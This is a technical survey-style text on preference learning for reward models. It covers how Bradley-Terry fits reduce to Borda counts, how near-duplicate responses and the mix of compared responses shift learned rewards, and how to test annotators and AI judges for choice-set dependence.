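Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study preference data with hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count. Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally common. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that works for any pool.

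Suppose a developer builds each pair by drawing two responses independently from a pool in which response $z$ has share $q(z)$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the fraction of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a tiny change in $r(y)$ makes no difference to the average loss, so the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the Borda count of $y$, if a response counts as tying with itself. The right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for $y$ against the same pool. Since the right side increases with $r(y)$, a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

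The fit only has to match each response's average win rate over the pool of compared responses. Its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out in that average. Changing the pool changes which errors cancel, so it can also change the learned reward.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that if annotators choose according to a Bradley-Terry model, the fit recovers the true preference for every pair in the data. The mix of compared responses then affects only how many labels this takes. If no Bradley-Terry model describes their choices exactly, training finds the closest one, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

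The same paper covers the extreme case where every "chosen" response comes from one source and every "rejected" response comes independently from another. A Bradley-Terry model then fits the data perfectly, and a response's score is the log of the ratio between how often the first source produces it and how often the second does. This holds even if nobody judges any individual response, so a good fit to such data is not evidence that the scores match people's preferences.

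The Borda result assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for each response and independently drawn pairs. A response that mostly faces weak opponents can win often without earning a high score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a trained policy's average value to users can fall below the best achievable, and finds that this gap has no upper bound for RLHF when the pairs aren't drawn independently. Real reward models also share parameters across responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

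Ranking by Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the earlier example with five annotators, the two who rank the responses B, A, C can move B to the top of the group's ranking by reporting B, C, A instead.

### A third response that reverses the order

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has an example with two types of user, equally common. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model with these scores:

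| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the pool contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, the users split almost evenly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(5) + \sigma(-6)\big] = \tfrac12(0.993 + 0.002) = 0.498$$

So $y_2$ has a very slight lead. Now add $y_3$, which neither type ranks first. The new pairs come out as follows:

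$$P(y_1 \succ y_3) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(4) + \sigma(1)\big] = \tfrac12(0.982 + 0.731) = 0.857$$

$$P(y_2 \succ y_3) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(-1) + \sigma(7)\big] = \tfrac12(0.269 + 0.999) = 0.634$$

With all three responses equally common, and each one tying with itself, the Borda counts are

$$y_1: \frac{0.5 + 0.498 + 0.857}{3} \approx 0.62 \qquad\qquad y_2: \frac{0.502 + 0.5 + 0.634}{3} \approx 0.55$$

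The order has reversed, and it also reverses if the ties are left out (0.68 and 0.57). Both types prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, but type A users mostly prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$, so the new comparisons help $y_1$ more than $y_2$. Solving for the scores puts $y_1$ ahead of $y_2$ by 0.32. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, when the true figure is still 49.8%.

This violates Arrow's IIA, because comparisons with a different response have changed the group's ordering of $y_1$ and $y_2$ even though no user has changed their mind. Each type's odds between the two are the same as before, as Luce's IIA requires. The paper proves that DPO has the same problem, because its implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda count. Ranking by the average of the users' scores would keep $y_2$ first in both cases, but pairwise labels from anonymous users don't reveal that average.

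Changing how often a response appears can have the same effect as adding a new one. In another of the paper's examples, both types give $y_3$ a score of 4, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common. Raising the share of $y_3$ in the pool from 2% to 4% moves $y_1$ above $y_2$, with the switch at about 3.7%.

Such a small change is enough only because $y_1$ and $y_2$ were nearly tied. To see how often the mix matters with real opinions, the researchers used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of answers. For 306 questions (20%), some mix gave a different ranking than an even mix did, and for 136 of those, some mix changed the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the mix from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.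 The result suggests that people often disagree in ways that make the mix matter, although survey answers aren't chatbot responses and the researchers inferred the groups' preferences from single choices with a logit model.

### Near-duplicates in the pool

Near-duplicates are common in generated text, and they change the mix of responses without adding new ideas. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings of each answer in a dataset depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses as well as on what people like. Someone could also add near-duplicates on purpose, since *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that it is easy to copy a response, or even a whole model, and tweak it slightly.

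Procaccia and colleagues define a property that would prevent copies from affecting the result. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is some distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one

- changes no existing response's score by more than $\delta$, and
- gives the new response a score within $\delta$ of the one it resembles.

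The definition applies when the labels for each pair match the whole population's preferences, both before and after a copy is added. With fewer labels, adding a copy could provide useful information simply because people judged the same response again.

The usual Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, even with a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite (regularisation). Procaccia and colleagues prove this using an example with three responses and three groups of people. In the first group, 40% of people tend to rank the responses a, b, c. Another 30% tend to rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% b, c, a. Overall, 64% of people prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The table shows each response's average win rate against the others, before and after someone adds an exact copy of c.

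| Response | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| b | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| c | 45.5% | 47.0% |

With the copy, a and b are each compared with c twice. Since b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, b overtakes a.

Developers can merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder to handle because some pairs will fall just outside any cut-off for merging and still count twice. A voting rule designed to ignore clones doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that for two such rules, instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs, the guarantees for perfect clones generally don't extend to approximate ones. But in real voting data, both rules often gave the same result with and without an approximate clone, especially when the two candidates were very similar.

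### Weighting responses by how much space they cover

Procaccia and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model but give less weight to responses in crowded parts of the pool. Their method represents each response as a point in a space $\mathcal S$ of possible responses. The points can be, for example, a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The method assigns every point in $\mathcal S$ to the nearest response in the dataset, and a response's weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space assigned to it.

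Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners. The responses at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375 each, and the one at (1, 0) has a weight of 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
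| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The original and the copy split the weight very unevenly, but their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The increase is smaller when the copy is closer to the original.

Finally, the method multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses:

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

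The second term penalizes large scores with strength $\lambda$. The resulting scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a low-weight response adds little to the score. If a, b and c have equal weights and the two copies of c split c's weight, a stays first.

The proof that this method is robust to approximate clones assumes that nearby responses have similar value to every annotator. Formally, there is a constant $K$ such that

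$$|r_i(y) - r_i(z)| \le K\,\|y - z\|$$

for every annotator $i$ and every two responses. Text can strain this assumption. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" differ by only two characters, and an embedding might place them close together, but readers should value them very differently. The weights would then treat a correct answer and a dangerous one as near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method no longer requires developers to find duplicates, but they still have to specify which responses count as close.

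The weights also depend on the boundaries of $\mathcal S$. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the loss an ordinary fit would minimise if the data covered all of $\mathcal S$ evenly. The scores therefore still depend on a pool of alternatives, now spread evenly over a space the developer chose. This makes copies harmless but doesn't restore Arrow's IIA. In the example with two user types, $y_3$ reversed the order of the other two responses without resembling either, and weighting by distance wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

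To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one with added near-copies and one without. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it when the copies were added. With the weighted loss, the average score for each topic stayed roughly the same. The results were similar for several choices of $\mathcal S$.

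It is encouraging that the method still worked when each description appeared in only one comparison, far fewer than the theory requires. But the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers added the copies themselves. They say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so neatly by topic.

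### Similar routes in robotics

Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. Robots often infer what people want from the routes or movements people choose, using a multinomial logit that roboticists call the Boltzmann model. Most movements have endless slight variations. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that if many similar routes pass an obstacle on the right and only one on the left, the logit predicts that people will usually go right, even if they like both sides equally.

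Their alternative, called LESS, divides each route's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the routes available:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward for route $\xi$, and the similarity $s$ shrinks as two routes become more different. Three nearly identical routes each have a denominator about three times as large as that of a route with no close neighbours, so together they get about as much probability as one route.

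Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, 77 of whom passed an attention check. One group chose between a left route and a right route of the same length, and 47.5% went left. Another group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% went left. The logit had predicted 23% for this group and LESS had predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the logit's prediction but not from that of LESS. With so few people, though, the true share going left could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, so the extra routes may have drawn some people to the right.

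These participants chose one option from sets of more than two, where similar options split the vote. Procaccia and colleagues found that copies of an option also distort scores learned from pairs. In both cases, the remedy is to give less weight to options that have many similar alternatives.

### When each pair has only one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it ranks responses by a rule as flawed as Borda count. They consider two standards from voting theory. A method is Condorcet consistent if it ranks first any response that a majority prefers to each of the others. It has pairwise majority consistency if it returns the ranking that matches the majority preference on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. Borda count can fail both. With the two user types, most people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and most prefer $y_2$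 to $y_3$, yet $y_1$ gets the highest score.

Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit meets both standards if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Ranking by Borda count is then the same as ranking by number of wins. Among $n$ responses, one that beats all the others has $n - 1$ wins and ranks first, because none of the others can have more than $n - 2$. The result holds even if the labels contain cycles and different people label different pairs.

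Having only one label per pair is probably common, because a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT also meet this condition if only one contractor ranked each set. The reward fitted to that prompt then puts the responses in the contractor's order, and adding a near-copy of one response can't reverse the order of any two responses already in the set.

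However, the theorem concerns the majority among the recorded labels, and each pair has only one label. If a different random user labels each of the three pairs in the example with two user types, $y_1$ has a 43% chance of winning both of its comparisons, while $y_2$ has only a 32% chance. The fit ranks first whichever response won both, so it puts $y_1$ first more often than $y_2$, even though slightly more users prefer $y_2$. Reward models also learn from many similar pairs across different prompts, which probably brings their scores closer to the Borda counts of the whole population, even if no pair has more than one label.

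Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental", since it results from limits on cost. If developers do collect several labels per pair, the paper proposes replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice:

$$-\sum_{y \ne z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac12\big]\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ to $z$ and 0 otherwise. This loss ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. It would put $y_2$ first with or without $y_3$. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes, treating the minority's answers as noise.

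Training on the majority's label makes a 51% majority count as much as a unanimous one, and the fit still isn't robust to clones. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three responses have equal scores. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win, which puts it first. Copies of other responses can't displace a response that beats every other, but when majority preferences form a cycle, the result still depends on the pool. Maximal lotteries, which pick a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner, are robust to exact clones but not to approximate ones.

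### What developers can do

To reconstruct the mix of responses, developers first need to record which model wrote each one, the prompt and sampling settings, the number of candidates generated, and the rules for discarding some candidates and pairing the rest. They can then estimate $q$, the distribution of responses that annotators compared, and state what the Borda counts are relative to.

Developers can then reweight the data towards a mix they prefer. If a type of response makes up a share $q$ of the pool and they want a share $t$, each response of that type gets a factor of $t/q$, and they multiply each pair's loss by the factors of both its responses. Suppose 80% of responses are casual and 20% formal, and the developers want equal shares. The factors are 0.625 for a casual response and 2.5 for a formal one, so a pair of casual responses gets a weight of about 0.39, a mixed pair 1.56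 and a pair of formal responses 6.25. The pairs with the largest weights are also the rarest, which makes the scores noisier, and reweighting can't make up for pairs that nobody compared.

A simple way to handle near-duplicates is to group responses that give the same answer and divide one unit of weight among the members of each group. Procaccia and colleagues go further and suggest treating each group as a single alternative, which would also give each alternative more comparisons. With either method, someone should check a sample of the groups by hand to catch cases like the two sentences about medicines. Developers should also decide whether they want equal weights at all. If they want to know how a response compares with what the current model usually produces, it matters how often the model gives each answer.

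The most direct way to check whether the mix affects the ranking is to refit the reward model on the same labels with a different mix, for example by halving the weight of one source model's responses, and see which responses swap places. Some will swap by chance, so the developer should also refit several times on random resamples of the original mix. If the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough to represent it, changing the mix should cause no more swaps than resampling does. Extra swaps mean that the ranking depends on the mix. They don't identify the cause, which could be differences between annotators, one person's inconsistent preferences or a reward model that is too simple.

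Distributional preference learning, the method named in the title of Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper, can help narrow this down. It predicts an average score for each response and a spread, which shows how much the response's value seems to vary with hidden context. The researchers tried it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The mixture of criteria was detectable from this drop even though the model wasn't told which criterion each label used. But the spread depends on assumptions about its shape, because anonymous pairwise labels can't determine how widely preferences vary. A large spread is therefore a reason to examine the responses and ask several annotators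 about them before relying on their scores.

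## Testing whether labels depend on the choice set

To test whether the other responses on the page influenced the annotators, a developer has to change those responses, keep everything else the same and collect new labels, though two thousand rankings can be enough. Refitting a reward model on a different mix of responses can show that its ranking is unstable, but it doesn't test for this influence.

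### The swap test

The simplest experiment fixes two responses, A and B, and changes the third. An annotator who ranks A above B when the third response is C, but B above A when it is D, has reversed. People also reverse when they see the same question twice, so the experiment needs repeated questions to measure this noise. A team could run it as follows:

1. Collect several hundred prompts or more with four responses each, and label the responses A, B, C and D at random.
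2. Randomly assign each prompt to a varied group or a repeated group, and randomly choose an annotator for it.
3. In the varied group, have the annotator rank A, B and C, and later rank A, B and D. In the repeated group, show the same three responses both times, using C for half the prompts and D for the other half.
4. Randomise which set comes first and where each response appears. For any one prompt, keep A and B in the same positions both times and put D where C was.
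5. Leave a day, or many other prompts, between the two rankings.
6. Count how often the order of A and B reverses in each group.

Annotators should rank all three responses instead of just picking the best. When they only pick the best, the third response can change the odds between A and B even if each person's tastes are fixed, because different people have different tastes, as in the pet example. In a full ranking, someone with fixed tastes puts A and B in the same order whatever the third response is. If a person's scores vary randomly from one occasion to the next, as a random utility model allows, reversals of A and B will be as common in the repeated group as in the varied group. Extra reversals in the varied group therefore suggest that the third response changed people's preferences.

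Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator ranks A above B when the third response is C, and $q$ the probability when it is D. If the two rankings are independent, the varied group's reversal rate minus the repeated group's is

$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The repeated group has to include both sets because one may be noisier than the other. Rajput and colleagues made a similar correction in their test of Jev. They ran every option set twice and subtracted the average squared difference between repeats from the squared shift in log-odds. On simulated data with no real shift, the result averaged zero, while a simpler measure based on absolute differences came out too high.

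The formula fails if annotators recognise an identical question and copy their earlier answer. The repeated group then looks less noisy than it is, which can cause a false alarm. This is why the gap in step 5 matters. An AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same input has no noise of this kind, but its near-ties may flip after any trivial edit. A better baseline for such a judge comes from changing something that shouldn't matter, such as a few words in the third response.

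### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the order reverses on 3% of repeated questions and 7% of varied ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.07 \times 0.93 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.07 - 0.03)^2} \approx 460$$

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With two groups and two rankings per prompt, that makes about 1,840 rankings.

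A noise rate of 3% is probably too low for people, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons. If the rates were 15% and 19%, detecting the same four-point gap would take about 1,380 prompts per group.

The swap test detects large shifts on some prompts well but easily misses small shifts on all of them, because the excess in reversals depends on the square of the shift. A four-point excess corresponds to a typical shift of 20 percentage points. If swapping C for D moved every preference from 50% to 60%, reversals would rise by only one point, and detecting that would take about 39,000 prompts per group. If the team can predict which way the third response will shift preferences, it can instead compare how often annotators rank A above B in each set. Detecting the same ten-point shift would then take about 385 judgements per group.

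### Planting a decoy or a paraphrase

The team makes a decoy by copying A and adding an obvious error, then does the same for B. It randomly assigns annotators to see A and B alone, with the flawed A, or with the flawed B. If annotators choose A more often when its flawed copy is present than when they see only A and B, their choices violate regularity, and no mixture of fixed tastes can explain them.

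Rankings make the decoy test more sensitive, because if people's tastes are fixed, the same share of people should rank A above B with either decoy. A fourth group could see a response that is as bad as the decoys but resembles neither A nor B, to check whether the resemblance matters.

The team can test for a different kind of dependence by adding a paraphrase of one option. Suppose people choose A half the time when they see only A and B, and the team adds a rewording of B, such as "feline" for "cat". A logit predicts that A's share will fall to a third, but the share will stay at a half if people treat the two wordings as one answer. A stable share would show that a logit fitted to choices from larger sets will be inaccurate, but not that anyone's preferences changed. Rankings can help here too, because the share of people who rank A above B shouldn't change if the wordings are only splitting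 votes.

| Change in how often people choose A | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| Decoy raises it from 50% to 57% | 790 |
| Decoy raises it from 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| Paraphrase lowers it from 50% to 33% | 135 |

These sample sizes assume independent judgements. Ten judgements of one prompt reveal less about prompts in general than one judgement of each of ten prompts, so the team should use many prompts with few judgements per prompt. It should also write down its main comparison in advance, as Rajput and colleagues did. A team that tries ten kinds of third response, testing each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

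The test should control the position of the responses as carefully as their content. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had AI judges from four open-weight model families compare pairs of answers in both orders. The judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers switched places. A judge guessing at random would reverse on half, so position must often have decided the outcome. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests eight AI judges on responses containing advertising, reports an average error of 31.4% after such a switch, and 24.4% for the steadiest judge. If adding a third response also changes where A and B appear, a team could easily mistake a position effect for choice-set dependence.

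### Results from AI judges

In an appendix to their study of how AI judges respond to superficial features, Tripathi and colleagues ran a swap test with two Llama 3 models as judges. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and replaced response C with response D while keeping A and B in the same order.

| Judge | Reversals with the changed response last | Reversals with the changed response first |
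|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The appendix reports no baseline from repeated questions, so some of these reversals could be noise. The gap between the columns is more informative. If repeated questions are equally noisy in both arrangements, noise accounts for at most the lower figure, so at least six points of the higher one come from the change of response. Rajput and colleagues also found larger shifts when the added option came first. A paraphrase of the wrong label moved Jev's log-odds by 0.57 when listed first and by 0.36 when listed last.

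Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, removed an option instead of swapping one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ranked the four answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, then ranked them again with one removed. Similarity, where 100 means the remaining answers kept their order, averaged between 65 and 81 when the removed answer was wrong and between 50 and 66 when it was correct.

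The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most random variation. But removing an answer also changes the positions of others, and the paper doesn't report how much a trivial edit would change the rankings. Once the correct answer is gone, there may also be little basis for ranking one wrong answer above another. The results show that these models' rankings were fragile, but they are weaker evidence about rankings of responses that differ in style or helpfulness.

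Later work has found the same sensitivity in survey answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model asked how important family is. When the options include "not at all important", the model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which had very little probability, might change those figures to 75% and 15%, so the odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

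*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test on AI-written responses. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four AI judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the best of two or three answers. In some sets of three, two answers came from closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the control sets, an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the two.

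Matching the replacement's strength mattered even though the researchers balanced the order of the answers. A judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content pulls every answer's share towards a third, which changes the odds by an amount that depends on the replacement's strength.

Replacing the unrelated answer with one from a related model raised the odds that judges chose the outsider over the remaining related answer by about 10% (95% interval: 5% to 17%). A planted paraphrase is meant to detect this kind of vote-splitting. But that estimate pools all the prompts, and when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift in log-odds fell from 0.10 to 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

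Pooling prompts can create a shift even if the judges obey Luce's IIA on every prompt, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Averaging over dog and cat lovers produces the same pattern. A reward model scores each response separately for each prompt, so the relevant comparison is within prompts.

Bakshi and colleagues also reanalysed ratings from 1,396 people who had each seen two to four AI answers on one screen. They found clear vote-splitting for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

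The software around a judge can also produce choice-set dependence. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests a classifier whose software divides the model's raw scores by a temperature that depends on the number of options. In one version, the temperature is 1.0 with ten options and 0.5 with eleven, so adding the eleventh option would double the log-odds between two others even if their raw scores stayed the same. The researchers reversed this step and still found that the gap between the correct label and a fixed rival grew with the number of options in both versions of the model.

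### Why no general test is cheap

Each of these experiments tests for a particular kind of dependence. A single test that catches any violation of Luce's IIA needs an enormous amount of data. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that the number of choices required to keep the worst-case error low must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$, apart from factors that depend on how the choice sets overlap. Here $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets under test. If the test covers every possible set drawn from $n$ responses, $d$ is about $n\,2^{n-1}$, so the required number of choices grows exponentially in $n$, roughly doubling with every two responses added.

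The proof starts with people who choose completely at random from every set, which satisfies IIA. It then makes small changes that cancel out. With three pairs, for example, people might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each slightly more than half the time. Each response still wins as often as before, so fitting a logit gives the same result, but the choices now violate IIA. The cycle could equally run the other way.

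A large collection of choice sets splits into many such cycles, and each can run in either direction, so there are exponentially many ways to violate IIA, and a tester doesn't know which to look for. The tester learns nothing from a single choice in a cycle, because both directions are equally likely. Only repeated choices from the same cycle help, and, as with shared birthdays, these become common once the number of observations is around the square root of the number of cycles.

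The bound is much smaller for a limited collection of sets. For all pairs of $n$ responses, it grows only in proportion to $n$. But it is a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a test this efficient exists. Most older general-purpose tests fit a logit with and without one of the alternatives and check whether the scores change. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations by Cheng and Long in which such tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples, and often missed real violations.

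A test can avoid the exponential bound by looking for one specific kind of violation. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, compare the logit with a richer model in which each alternative raises or lowers the score of every other by a fixed amount. They fit both models and calculate

$$D = 2\,(\log L_{\text{richer}} - \log L_{\text{logit}})$$

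where $L$ is the probability that each fitted model gives to the observed choices. If the logit is correct and the dataset is large, $D$ follows a known distribution, so an unusually high value is evidence against IIA. With six items, the richer model has 24 more free parameters than the logit, while a model that allows any violation at all has 124 more.

In simulations with six items, the test against the richer model wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended, and detected violations almost every time even with moderate amounts of data. The test against the fully general model rejected IIA far too often when it was true, unless the sample was large.

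The test can miss other kinds of violation. For example, if C helps A only when D is also present, a model that adds up separate effects can't represent this properly. The data must also include choice sets of more than one size, because sets of a single size can't determine the separate effects. The test also assumes that the same items appear in many sets, but in text data every prompt has its own responses. A team working with text would have to estimate effects for types of alternative, such as near-copies or flawed copies, which would mean returning to planted designs.

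### Choice sets that weren't assigned at random

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander applied their test to two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops, and strongly rejected IIA. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, argue that this was probably a false positive, because different people had different options and those options were related to their preferences.

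They illustrate the problem with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three-quarters of the time. Offering a fish as well doesn't change how often either group chooses a dog. But three-quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three-quarters of the dog people also see a fish.

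Cat people and dog people are then equally common among those who see two animals, and the dog gets 50% of choices. Among those who see the fish, dog people outnumber cat people nine to one, and the dog gets 70%. The fish had no effect on anyone, but it looks as if it made dogs more popular, which would violate regularity. If everyone had seen both sets, the dog's share would have been 62.5% in each.

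Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of assignment can produce any pattern of choices, even if every individual obeys Luce's IIA. Without information about the choosers, no statistical test can distinguish confounding from a real effect of the alternatives. In the San Francisco data, analysts had worked out each person's options from their circumstances. Walking was an option only for journeys under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for travellers' characteristics, the model with context effects no longer fitted significantly better than the one without them (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

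Preference data could have the same problem if, for example, a company shows three drafts to its heaviest users and two to everyone else, or a personalised model writes each user's candidates. Assigning the sets at random prevents this. If random assignment isn't possible, developers can weight each choice by one over the probability that the person would see that set. In the pet example, the weights bring the dog's share back to 62.5% in both sets. The method works only if everyone had some chance of seeing every set and the developers know what determined those chances. Companies are well placed to meet the second condition because their own software assigns the sets and can record the probabilities.

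The alternative is to include people's characteristics in the choice model, but these must capture all the relevant differences in taste. When Tomlinson and colleagues did this with hotel bookings from Expedia, context effects were still significant. Some confounding may have remained, though, because variables such as the number of children and the length of the stay can hardly describe everything a person wants in a hotel.

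### What pairs alone can reveal

A developer who has only pairwise labels can't test Luce's IIA, but can test whether one score per item fits the pairs. Bakshi and colleagues did this with 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, but their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts, relative to pairs of unrelated models. A likely reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently.

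Two responses sampled from the same policy are also near-copies, so reward models might underestimate the difference between them. The evidence is mixed. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

Pairwise comparisons can also reveal intransitive choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred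 to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such cycles. Suppose each item has a fixed score, and on every comparison the model adds independent random noise of the same kind to both scores and picks the higher. Then if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this condition and compared the shortfall with what noise alone would produce, without assuming a particular noise distribution. They rejected noise around a single ordering as an explanation for nearly every combination of model and task, and for every combination when they held the prompt wording and order fixed.

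They call the explanation they reject a random utility model, but the definition used here is broader and also covers mixtures of different orderings. Their own explanation is such a mixture, in which a model sometimes answers according to one ordering and sometimes according to another. This mixture often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single Bradley-Terry model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

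A mixture doesn't account for everything, since the fit for Gemma 4 31B gave a single ordering in three of the four tasks, even though the test had rejected a single ordering. The results also don't show choice-set dependence in the sense of a third response changing a preference, because the models never saw more than two items at a time. A team that finds cycles in an AI judge's labels has good reason to doubt that one score per response is enough, but it still needs a swap test to find out whether the other responses shown are part of the cause.

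## Fitting models in which the other alternatives matter

When a test shows that one fixed score per response doesn't describe people's choices, a developer can fit a model in which the other alternatives matter. These models range from small changes to the logit, which handle paraphrases and mixed tastes, to neural networks that can reproduce almost any pattern. More flexible models need more data, and they make it easier to mistake differences between people for changes in one person's preferences.

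### Mixtures and nested logit

A mixed logit divides the population into groups, each with its own fixed scores. If group $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the population and gives response $y$ a score of $r_k(y)$, then

$$P(y \mid S) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \frac{e^{r_k(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r_k(y')}}$$

In the pet example, one group scores "dog" far above either word for cat, and the other scores it far below. "Dog" then gets half of all choices whether or not "feline" is an option. Tomlinson and colleagues describe this as IIA failing for the group but not for any individual. Like every mixture of fixed tastes, a mixed logit satisfies regularity, so it can't reproduce an attraction effect that raises the target's share.

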